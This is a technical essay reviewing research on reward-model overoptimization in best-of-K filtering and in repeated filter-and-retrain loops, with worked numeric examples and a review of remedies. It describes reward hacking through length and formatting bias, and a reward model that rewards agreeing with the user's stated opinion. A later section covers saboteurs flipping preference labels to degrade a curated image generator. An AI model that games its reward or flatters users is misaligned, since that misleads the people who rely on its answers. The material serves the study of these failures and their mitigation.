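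Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 labels from a different gold judge, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. In several runs, the judge's score showed the familiar rise and fall as selection got stronger. In others, selecting by the reward model lowered the judge's score from the start, so the best policy was not to select. The 2022 curve can't fit that outcome if $\alpha$ is positive, because it then rises at first.

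They also offer a proof that, as K grows, quality under best-of-K either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. The theorem covers any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, which seems too general. In the example with rare large errors, quality rises, falls to 0.83 at K = 256, and then climbs to about 1.75 at K = 1,600, because the sample then contains about 16 overrated answers and the best of them is selected. Capping quality wouldn't remove the second reversal. The result holds when average quality has a single peak as a function of the score's percentile, which may well be the usual case.

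The largest losses come from tests with checkable answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers per question and used an OpenAssistant reward model to select among them. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 answers. It fell from 11.5 to 8.5 percent on the harder MATH-500, and from 17.3 to 1.7 percent on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Formatting may explain part of this, because the prompt required the final answer in a fixed form and the reward model gave higher scores to long answers that didn't use it.

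Filters typically use 10 to 30 candidates per prompt, and the evidence of harm in that range is much weaker. In the RAFT experiments, human judges still preferred the model trained with K = 32 to the one trained with K = 8. But a developer who pools the answers to all prompts and keeps the top 1 percent selects about as strongly as best-of-100, so using few candidates per prompt doesn't always protect against harm.

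Nearly all these experiments measure the selected answers, not models trained on them. A trained model inherits some of the answers' faults, but probably to a lesser degree, since retrained models also tend to fall short of the selected answers in quality. Aouad and colleagues approximated KL-penalized reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers and found the same scaling, but they leave actual training and human preferences to future work. Gao and colleagues did train with reinforcement learning, and the gold score peaked somewhat higher than with best-of-K before it fell.

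### Length, formatting and agreement with the user

A reward model can learn to prefer longer answers even when the raters have no such preference. Suppose informative answers are better and also tend to be longer. Accurate judgments will then favor longer answers on average, and the model may use length as a proxy for information. Selecting the highest-scoring answers then favors padded ones. Gao and colleagues mention that very long answers were a real problem in related experiments, even where a short answer would have been better.

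Yu and colleagues give an example in which the reward model ranked a wrong solution first among 1,000. The question was about how much laundry three people do. The solution had numbered steps and an equation for each person, but it mixed up two quantities and arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100. It also left out the required answer line. It was laid out like a careful solution, and the score apparently depended more on that than on the arithmetic.

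The size of such biases varies a lot between reward models. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model still prefers the better answer when style varies and the differences in content are subtle. Liu and colleagues report that their earlier 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.1 on RewardBench and 64.7 on RM-Bench, while their 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 93.0 and 81.1. The older model's 28-point drop is an upper limit on the effect of style, because subtle differences in content account for some of it. The new model had far more carefully cleaned training data, and its 16-point improvement on RM-Bench suggests that much of the older model's weakness came from its training comparisons.

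Language-model judges have similar biases, and these can change a result. In the General Preference Model experiment described earlier, adjusting for length reversed the ranking of the two trained models.

A developer can separate the raters' share of a length bias from the reward model's by collecting new judgments on pairs that differ mainly in length. If raters choose the longer answer 60 percent of the time, the gap in Bradley-Terry scores should be $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the reward model scores the longer answer 1 point higher, the other 0.59 comes from how the model was fitted. The raters' 0.41 might be a bias or a reasonable preference for detail, and graders with more time and better tools can help determine which.

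A bias toward agreeing with the user is more likely to begin with the raters, who may prefer an answer that supports what they already think. Gao and colleagues describe the general problem as labelers choosing what only appears to match their intent, and mention a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. The network can then favor agreement even on topics where the raters would have known better. A direct test keeps two answers fixed and changes only the opinion the user states in the prompt. If the user's claim that a sum comes to 12 raises the score of the answer "12" relative to "15", the size of the change measures the bias.

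### Why accuracy on held-out pairs can miss the failure

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs of ordinary answers. In the example with rare large errors, 98 percent of random pairs contain no overrated answer, and the reward model ranks all of those correctly. It also ranks about half of the rest correctly, for a total accuracy of 99 percent. The reward model with normal errors is only 75 percent accurate, yet at K = 256 it selects answers with a quality of 2.00, compared with 0.83 for the model with rare large errors. The accuracy test weights every answer equally, but best-of-256 selection depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring answers.

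Validation results have some value. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand selection equally well, whether they reached that loss through a larger network or more data. But their reward models all learned from the same judge and shared an architecture, so they probably made similar kinds of error, which may not be true of reward models from different developers.

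Comparisons of unrelated reward models are less reassuring. Liu and colleagues found that high RewardBench scores often don't carry over to other benchmarks, and they cite studies in which RewardBench scores were only weakly, or even inversely, related to performance in best-of-N selection and training. In their tests, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.0 on RewardBench but 67.9 on RMB, which is closer to filtering because it includes best-of-N questions. Their smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2 on RewardBench and 74.5 on RMB. A developer who chose between the two by RewardBench score would have picked the model that did almost 7 points worse on RMB.

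A benchmark with best-of-N questions doesn't guarantee safe selection either. Yu and colleagues tested that 0.6-billion-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model from the same series on GSM8K. Both showed the rise and fall, and both did worse than the older OpenAssistant model. These were the smallest models in the series, so the larger ones may perform better.

Generative judges can also reach the right verdict by luck. Wang and colleagues found that 44 percent of the correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge came with flawed written critiques, the highest share in their study. This mismatch between reasoning and result was very rare on mathematics problems, which have many possible wrong answers.

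### Checks for someone running a filter

The developer can sort the kept answers into bands by score and collect new human verdicts on each band. Raters, who don't see the scores, compare answers from each band with other candidates for the same prompts. Under Bradley-Terry, an answer 2 points ahead should win 88 percent of the time. In the example with normal errors, it would win only about 70 percent of the time because half the gap is error, but the win rate would still rise from band to band. If the win rate levels off, that suggests further selection is pointless. If it falls in the top band, the filter is selecting for scoring errors. With 100 verdicts per band, the margin of error is 6 to 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large fall but not a small one.

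**A second reward model.** If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, its scores for the selected answers are a fair estimate of their quality. In the normal example, the first model scores the best of 4 at 1.46, while an independent second model would on average give the correct score of 0.73. If the two models share half of their error variance, the second model's average score is 1.09, which still includes half of the first model's overestimate. Independent models are hard to find. According to Liu and colleagues, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model, directly or indirectly, or learned from very similar data. The second model should therefore use a different network and be trained on judgments from different raters.

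Training on a random set the same size as the kept set, the control described earlier, shows whether the filter contributes anything. A second control can use a random set that also matches the kept set's lengths. If the filtered model beats the random control but not the length-matched one, the filter has mainly been selecting for length.

**Quality against K.** This doesn't require a new experiment for each K. If people grade all $N$ candidates for a prompt, and $q_{(i)}$ is the grade of the candidate with the $i$-th lowest score, the expected grade of the best of K is

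$$\sum_{i=K}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{K-1}}{\binom{N}{K}}\; q_{(i)}$$

Each fraction is the probability that candidate $i$ has the highest score in a random group of K. Suppose people grade A, B, C and D at 1, 3, 2 and 0. The expected grade is 1.5 for K = 1, 1.83 for K = 2, 1.5 for K = 3 and 1.0 for K = 4, so the filter should choose from two candidates rather than four. A real curve needs an average over many prompts, and 100 prompts with 16 candidates each would take 1,600 grades.

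### Which remedies have support

The simplest remedy is a smaller K, which the developer can read directly from the curve. Khalaf and colleagues automate the choice with a method called HedgeTune, which takes a calibration sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores and finds the K at which average quality stops rising. The true scores must be trustworthy, but they are needed only for this sample. HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule, in which the developer draws one of the K candidates with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. This is Luce choice with an adjustable strength $\lambda$. In a simulation where scores were wrong only for the top 5 percent of answers, the tuned soft rule raised average quality by about 10 percent over best-of-K once K reached about 50.

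Pessimistic scores subtract a penalty from answers that the reward model is unlikely to judge well. Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce one of the reward model's internal layers on ordinary answers. It does this badly for unusual answers, so its error serves as the penalty. Training it takes prompts and generated answers but no labels. They trained it only on GSM8K and then applied it to all three tests:

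| Selection by | GSM8K, best K / K = 512 | MATH-500, best K / K = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best K / K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

Both rules beat the plain reward model in every case, though neither fully removed the decline. On the two harder tests, ignoring the score worked best, so the reward model made selection worse there and the benefit came from choosing typical answers. Choosing typical answers suits questions with one correct answer in a fixed format. The best poem, however, may be an unusual one, so the same penalty could remove it.

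An ensemble uses the average or the lowest of several reward models' scores. In the normal example, averaging four models with independent errors raises the true quality of the top-scoring sample of 16 from 1.25 to 1.58. If half of the error variance is common to all four, quality rises only to 1.39, and adding more models does not reduce the shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues found in experiments that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", in the words of the title of their 2023 paper, which both Aouad and Yu cite.

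Length correction subtracts the estimated effect of length from each score. In the earlier example with $b = 2$ and $c = 0.5$, removing the $2L$ term raises the quality of the highest-scoring of 16 answers from zero to 1.77. But the correction should subtract only the part of the length effect that exceeds what well-informed readers prefer. Removing the whole correlation between score and length would also penalize answers that are long because they contain more. The fresh verdicts on pairs of different lengths provide the estimate of this excess, and without them the correction may replace one bias with another.

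New comparisons can correct the reward model, especially if raters judge the answers it now ranks highest. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning by assuming that the coefficients stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, replacing the reward model $k$ times over a total distance $d$ raises the final gold score by $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d \log k$, where $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the coefficient of decline under reinforcement learning. The estimate covers only the errors that appear as answers move away from the training data. Ordinary noise remains, and new comparisons from the same raters will repeat any bias they have.

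## What happens when filtering and retraining are repeated

After each round, the retrained model usually generates the candidates for the next. The filter then selects from outputs that earlier filtering has already shaped, so a modest preference for one kind of answer can grow until the model produces little else. Ferbach and colleagues analyzed this process for users who pick by Luce choice, as in their account of JourneyDB, assuming that the scores never change and that each new model reproduces the kept set exactly.

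### One round as a change in shares

Let $p_t(x)$ be the share of output $x$ in what the model writes after $t$ rounds. The model draws $K$ independent candidates, a user keeps one, and the next model learns the distribution of kept outputs. If $s(x) = e^{r(x)}$ is the strength of output $x$, its new share is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\, H(x), \qquad H(x) = K\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{s(x)}{s(x) + s(x_1) + \dots + s(x_{K-1})}\right]$$

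$H(x)$ is $K$ times the probability that $x$ is chosen over $K-1$ other random samples, $x_1$ to $x_{K-1}$. The factor $K$ appears because $x$ could have been in any of the $K$ positions. A probability can't exceed 1, so the share of $x$ can grow at most $K$-fold in one round, however high its score. A small $K$ therefore slows the drift.

As $K$ grows, the average of $e^r$ over the candidates settles at its expected value. One round then multiplies each share by the exponential of its score and rescales the results to add up to 1:

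$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The table below shows how a model changes if it starts out writing A, B, C and D equally often. The last column gives A's share if users choose between only two candidates.

| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Average score | A with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.50 | 25.0% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% | 1.49 | 38.3% |
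| 2 | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.84 | 53.5% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 1.95 | 68.0% |

With K = 2, A passes 95 percent in the seventh round instead of the third. The destination is the same.

After $t$ rounds in the large-K limit, the shares are proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$. This is the ideal RLHF solution with a penalty weight of $\beta = 1/t$ on drift from the original model. The weight is 1 after one round, 0.33 after three and 0.1 after ten. In RLHF, the developer chooses $\beta$, but repeated filtering lowers it every round even if no one intends it. Although each round keeps the new model fairly close to the previous one, nothing keeps it close to the original.

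### Why variety in score disappears

In the large-K limit, each round raises the mean of the exponentiated score $e^r$ by its variance divided by its mean. In the running example, $e^r$ starts with a mean of 2.87 and a variance of 7.55, so the first round adds 2.63. The next two rounds add 1.23 and 0.43, which brings the mean to 7.15, just below the maximum of $e^2 = 7.39$.

For any $K$, Ferbach and colleagues prove a guaranteed minimum rise:

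$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest score of any output the first model can write. The expectation rises as long as outputs differ in score, but it can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the variance must shrink to zero. The filter relies on this variance to improve the model, so the gains from each round must shrink to zero too.

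If the first model gives the top-scoring outputs some positive probability, the loop converges to those outputs in their original proportions. Two very different answers that tie for the top score and start at a ratio of 3 to 1 stay at 3 to 1. The theorem therefore implies a loss of variety in score, but not necessarily in content. However, a reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. If one answer scores just 0.1 higher than another, each round multiplies the odds in its favor by $e^{0.1}$, which compounds to a factor of about 20 after 30 rounds.

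Ferbach and colleagues tested the prediction with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and simulated Luce choices selected 2,500 for retraining. Each image's score was 5 times the probability that a classifier gave to "airplane". Over ten rounds the average score rose steadily and the model collapsed to generating airplanes.

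A second run scored each image by the classifier's confidence in its most likely class. This score doesn't specify a preferred class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more and more unequal. A small difference in average confidence is enough to cause this. If the score were 5 times the confidence, and the average confidence were 0.95 for trucks and 0.85 for cats, trucks would score 0.5 higher on average. If every image had the average score for its class, ten rounds would multiply the odds of trucks over cats by $e^5$, or about 148. A developer who chose this score to keep sharp, recognizable images would also unintentionally determine which subjects the model draws.

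### How reference data limits the drift

Reference data changes the outcome because the same fixed distribution enters every round. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of curated to reference data, so that $\lambda = 0.2$ means one curated example for every five reference examples. The update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \lambda\, p_t(x)\, H(x)}{1+\lambda}$$

A limit on the drift follows from the fact that $H$ never exceeds $K$. Suppose the model starts at the reference distribution, and after some round no output is more than $M$ times as common as in the reference data. Filtering multiplies a share by at most $K$, so after the next round the ratio is at most $(1 + \lambda K M)/(1+\lambda)$. If $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, repeating this step never takes the ratio above $1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$. The KL divergence can't exceed the logarithm of the largest ratio, which gives the bound that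 Ferbach and colleagues prove:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\log\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big)$$

With K = 4 and $\lambda = 0.2$, no output ever becomes more than 2.5 times as common as in the reference data, and the divergence stays below 0.92.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, derive the same condition by a different method. They write it as a reference share above $1 - 1/K$, which is equivalent to $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$. They prove that the loop converges to a single distribution from any starting point when this condition holds.

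Suppose two models write different outputs with probability $d$ when their draws are paired as closely as possible. Their sets of $K$ candidates then differ with probability at most $Kd$, so the users' picks differ at most that often. Mixing in reference data multiplies this bound by the curated share. With $K = 4$ and a curated share of one sixth, any difference between the two models shrinks by at least a third each round. Zhao and colleagues show that the end point is unstable without reference data, because a slight change in the scores can break a tie and remove an output that would otherwise have survived.

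The condition becomes very demanding as K grows. It requires a reference share above 75 percent for K = 4, 90 percent for K = 10 and nearly 97 percent for K = 30. But it is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, give a formula for where the loop settles at fixed scores in the large-K limit. If $\eta$ is the curated share, the final distribution is

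$$p(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\frac{Z}{Z - \eta\, e^{r(x)}}$$

where the number $Z$ is the final average of $e^r$. For the four answers, with equal shares in the reference data, this gives:

| Reference share | A | B | C | D | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| One half | 55.5% | 17.5% | 14.0% | 13.0% | 1.16 |
| Five sixths | 32.8% | 24.1% | 21.9% | 21.2% | 0.68 |

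The last row corresponds to $\lambda = 0.2$. Its divergence from the reference data is 0.016, far below the bound of 0.92, even though selection among unlimited candidates is stronger than with K = 4. The bound must also hold when an output that is very rare in the reference data wins nearly every comparison.

The table also shows a drawback of reference data. An output's share can't fall below its share of the reference data multiplied by the reference share, so D keeps at least 12.5 percent in the second row. This minimum protects bad answers as much as good but unpopular ones.

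Some improvement does survive the mixing. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected exponentiated score stays above its starting value by at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^3}\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

For the four answers with K = 4 and $\lambda = 0.2$, this guarantees a rise from 2.87 to 2.96. The guaranteed rise is largest at $\lambda = 1/2$. A repeat of the classifier-confidence run with real photographs mixed in used this ratio. In that run, the class proportions stayed roughly equal, while the average score rose and leveled off. The divergence bound covers $\lambda = 1/2$ only for K = 2.

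A developer can also choose the reference data to protect particular outputs. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 percent of a model's images, although the users preferred airplanes. They assigned each class a collection cost and looked for the cheapest mix that met this minimum. In the resulting mix, each protected class made up 24.3 percent of the reference data. Reference data made up 33 percent of the training data, so it alone brought each protected class to about 8 percent of training ($0.33 \times 0.243 = 0.08$). After 20 rounds, the four classes had shares of 8.4 to 11.3 percent. An equal mix of all ten classes, with reference data making up 50 percent of training, cost slightly less (41,000 units against 44,043) but left the four classes at 5.9 to 7.7 percent. The mix chosen to meet the minimum contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs,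 so it gave those classes no protection.

### Raters with different or hostile preferences

The results so far assume that all users share one score for each output. Zhao and colleagues add a random term to each score to represent both differences between raters and inconsistency in a single rater. In Ferbach's paper, users pick by Luce choice, so lower-scoring candidates sometimes win, although Zhao and colleagues describe its curator as noise-free and certain to select the highest-scoring candidate. Their model extends Ferbach's by letting the noise differ from one output to another, but only in the large-K results. For finite K, the theorems require the same noise distribution for every output, which rules out some outputs being more controversial than others.

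In the large-K results, the loop favors outputs with a higher average exponentiated score, which gives an advantage to outputs that raters disagree about. Suppose every rater scores answer A at 2, while half the raters score answer X at 3 and the other half at −1. X has the lower average score (1 against 2), but its average exponentiated score is 10.2, compared with 7.4 for A, so X would eventually displace A. This result depends on drawing the noise separately for each candidate, as if a different person judged each one, but real users who compare several images apply the same tastes to all of them.

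Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, have a model that handles this case, although they designed it for sabotage. A fraction $\phi$ of users choose by different scores $\tilde r$, and each user judges all the candidates in a choice. In the large-K limit,

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

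If the two camps in the example are equally large, the loop settles at about 76 percent A and 24 percent X, even without reference data. When X is rare, the people who like it pick it often enough to make it more common, and when A is rare, the people who dislike X do the same for A. So lasting disagreement can preserve variety. But a filter that used a single Bradley-Terry score fitted to the pooled verdicts would drive X out, because A beats X in 61 percent of pooled comparisons.

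With hostile users, what matters is how their scores relate to everyone else's. The formula implies that the ordinary users' expected exponentiated score changes in one round by

$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r}, e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

Users who click at random have zero covariance with the others, so they slow the improvement but don't change where it ends. Users whose preferences partly agree with the majority's have positive covariance and help. Only negative covariance can turn the improvement into a decline. Wei and Zhang derive upper and lower bounds of this form for finite K. As printed, the lower bound can be too high when the covariance is positive, but the direction is right.

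Suppose 20 percent of users sabotage the ratings by reversing the scores of the four answers, giving the best answer, A, −1 and the worst, D, 2. The first round still raises the expected exponentiated score, by 1.72 instead of 2.63. But over many rounds, the model settles at about 83 percent A and 17 percent D, while B and C disappear.

Wei and Zhang's experiments had a worse outcome with the same percentage. They retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, generating 50,000 images per round and keeping 25,000, and scored the classes from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks. With honest labels, the model moved toward airplanes. When attackers reversed a carefully chosen 20 percent of the comparison labels, it produced mainly the three lowest-scoring classes. When they reversed labels at random, it still produced a reasonable share of the two highest-scoring classes, though results varied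 a lot between runs. After one round, the average score was 6.36 with honest labels and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the various attacks. An equal mix of the ten classes would average 5.5. In a similar test with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, scores also rose with honest labels and fell under attack.

The reward model probably explains the contrast with the 83 percent in the calculation. In the calculation, each hostile user controls only their own picks. In the experiments, the labels trained a reward model that then scored every image, so well-chosen false labels could change the scores of images far beyond the labeled pairs. Adding real photographs limited the saboteurs' effect by pulling the class proportions back toward the real data, but it did not move them toward what users preferred.

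### Models that train on each other's outputs

Web data contains the outputs of many models, so one model's kept set can become part of another's training data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyzes two models that each train on real data, unfiltered outputs and human-curated outputs, some of which come from the other model. With enough real data, the pair still converges to a single stable state. But giving one model more curated data can lower that model's alignment, defined as its average score by its own users' standards.

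Suppose extra curation makes a caption-writing model's output 1 point clearer and 1 point less detailed each round. An image model trains on the captions, and the caption model then trains on descriptions of its images. In this loop, 80 percent of any lost detail carries over to the next round, and each lost point of detail lowers clarity by 0.4 points in the following round. After one round, clarity is up by 1 point, so a test at that stage would make more curation look beneficial. But the loss of detail grows from 1 point to 1.8, then 2.44, and eventually 5. By the fifth round, the captions are less clear than they would have been without the extra curation, and in the long run clarity is down by $0.4 \times 5 - 1 = 1$ point.

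Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with two linked features, but the loop is unstable with the numbers they use. Disturbances along one direction grow by a factor of 1.64 per round, so the models would never reach the state the example describes. The mechanism doesn't depend on this instability, since the loop in the caption example settles. Their simulation with 24 features also shows a reversal. When the two models were strongly linked, curating the first model's data lowered the second model's alignment, even though the direct effect of the curation was in the right direction.

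In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, users of one image generator preferred warm colors and users of the other preferred cool ones. Each round used 8,000 training samples per model, half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated samples for the warm model, which raised its curated share from 50 to 60 percent, and compared the results after 54 rounds. The added samples helped the warm model in the settings where at most 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered its score in a setting with a higher share. When all of the cool model's curated data came from the warm model, more curation of the warm model's data tended to hurt the cool model as well.

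These results come from a direct conflict between two groups of users, which is the case most likely to backfire. They matter for filtering because a developer who downloads a curated dataset often doesn't know whose preferences shaped it.

### Users whose preferences follow the model

People may come to like what they see often. Wei and colleagues represent each output by a list of features and the users' preferences by a list of weights on those features. The score is the weighted sum, multiplied by a constant $\tau$ that sets how sharply users choose. After each round, the weights move a fraction $\beta$ of the way toward the average features of the model's current output. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the RLHF penalty.)

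An early lead can then decide the outcome. Suppose a model writes 60 percent formal answers and 40 percent casual ones, and users start with no preference. Let $\tau = 5$ and $\beta = 0.3$, with many candidates per choice. The first round doesn't change the model, but users come to like formal answers slightly more because they see more of them. The formal share then rises to 67 percent in the second round, 81 in the third, 94 in the fourth and 99 in the fifth. If the model had started with 40 percent formal answers, casual ones would have taken over at the same speed. The winner depends on which style the first model happened to write more often, whereas with fixed preferences the style users liked best at the start wins.

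Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, every output can be such an end point. But their proof that an output locks in requires a starting share well above 60 percent. For features as distinct as those in the example, it applies only if the output starts with at least 87.5 percent of the total and users already strongly prefer it. The broader claim about early leads rests on simulations and experiments.

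Their main CIFAR-10 runs give only limited support for it. When users initially preferred airplanes, the airplane share rose from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent over 20 rounds, and when they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant. But $\beta$ was 0.01, so the preferences still had about 82 percent of their original weights at the end. Fixed preferences would have produced much the same result. In a more informative run with $\beta = 0.3$, the preferences first weakened because the model's early output was mixed, and concentration slowed. As airplanes became more common, the preference for them recovered and concentration resumed.

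When 90 percent of each training batch came from real photographs, the runs that started from airplane and cat preferences both stayed near equal class proportions. This agrees with the paper's theorem that enough reference data leads to a single end point, whatever users preferred at first. But the theorem's condition is far stricter than the experiment's setup. At $\tau = 5$, the curated share can be at most about one in ten billion, so a batch of 5,000 images could not include even one curated image.

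### From the theorems to language-model training

The mathematics assumes that each new model matches the mixture of kept and reference data exactly. This makes the predicted change too fast, even for small images. If a classifier recognizes airplanes with certainty and $\tau = 5$, airplanes score 5 points higher than every other class, and the large-K formula predicts that their share will rise from 10 to 94 percent in a single round. The generator in Wei and colleagues' main experiment took up to 20 rounds to pass 95 percent, and a different type of generator had reached only 60 percent by the tenth round. Each round used a short fine-tuning run that moved the model only partway toward the kept set. The first kept sets were also limited by the number of airplanes available, since a pool of 10,000 images with about 1,000 airplanes can't provide 5,000 different airplane images.

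The formula predicted where the loop settles more accurately when half the training data were real photographs than when 90 percent were. With half real data, it predicted an airplane share of 55 percent, and the experiment settled at around 50. With 90 percent, it predicted 19 percent, but the reported proportions stayed close to equal. In both cases the model drifted less than predicted.

The assumption of exact fitting is even less accurate for language models. If a developer keeps one answer per prompt, the training data contains only one sample from the distribution the model should learn for that prompt. The model has to generalize from other prompts, so selection acts on habits that many answers share, such as length, tone or layout. A habit with a small advantage can spread to prompts where nobody compared answers. Rare outputs also disappear sooner than the formulas suggest, because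 each kept set is finite. After three rounds in the running example, D's share is 0.012 percent, so a kept set of 2,500 answers would most likely contain no copy of D, and a later change in the scores could not bring it back.

In the text experiments described earlier, vocabulary hardly narrowed over many rounds of RAFT, but the variety of equations fell sharply in Zeng and colleagues' runs that checked only the final answer. The older answers that restored Llama 2 Chat's ability to rhyme worked much like reference data.

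The multi-model study by Zhang and colleagues includes a direct test on text. One copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, learned to summarize long articles, and another learned to paraphrase short texts. In an extreme setting, each trained only on data generated by the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but their scores on the other task's inputs improved. A developer who tested only the intended prompts would have missed this change. The result is little evidence about collapse either way, because the two tasks used such different inputs. Wei and colleagues also tested lock-in with GPT-2 on news articles in four topics. This brings their theory closer to language models, but scoring articles by topic is far simpler than judging which answer is better.

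The theorems also treat the score as known and fixed, but they apply to whatever score the filter uses, whether or not it measures quality. A loop with a faulty reward model will therefore maximize the faulty score, and errors that hardly matter in one round can accumulate. If the reward model overrates one style by half a point, then in the large-K limit, ten rounds multiply that style's odds relative to an equally good one by $e^5$, or about 148.

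Refitting the reward model each round helps only if its errors change from round to round. If each new model overrated or underrated the style by an independent amount, typically half a point, the errors would partly cancel. After ten rounds they would typically add up to about 1.6 points instead of 5, and the odds would be off by a factor of about 5. But a reward model built from the same base model and fitted to new comparisons from the same raters may well repeat the old error, which would keep the total close to 5 points.
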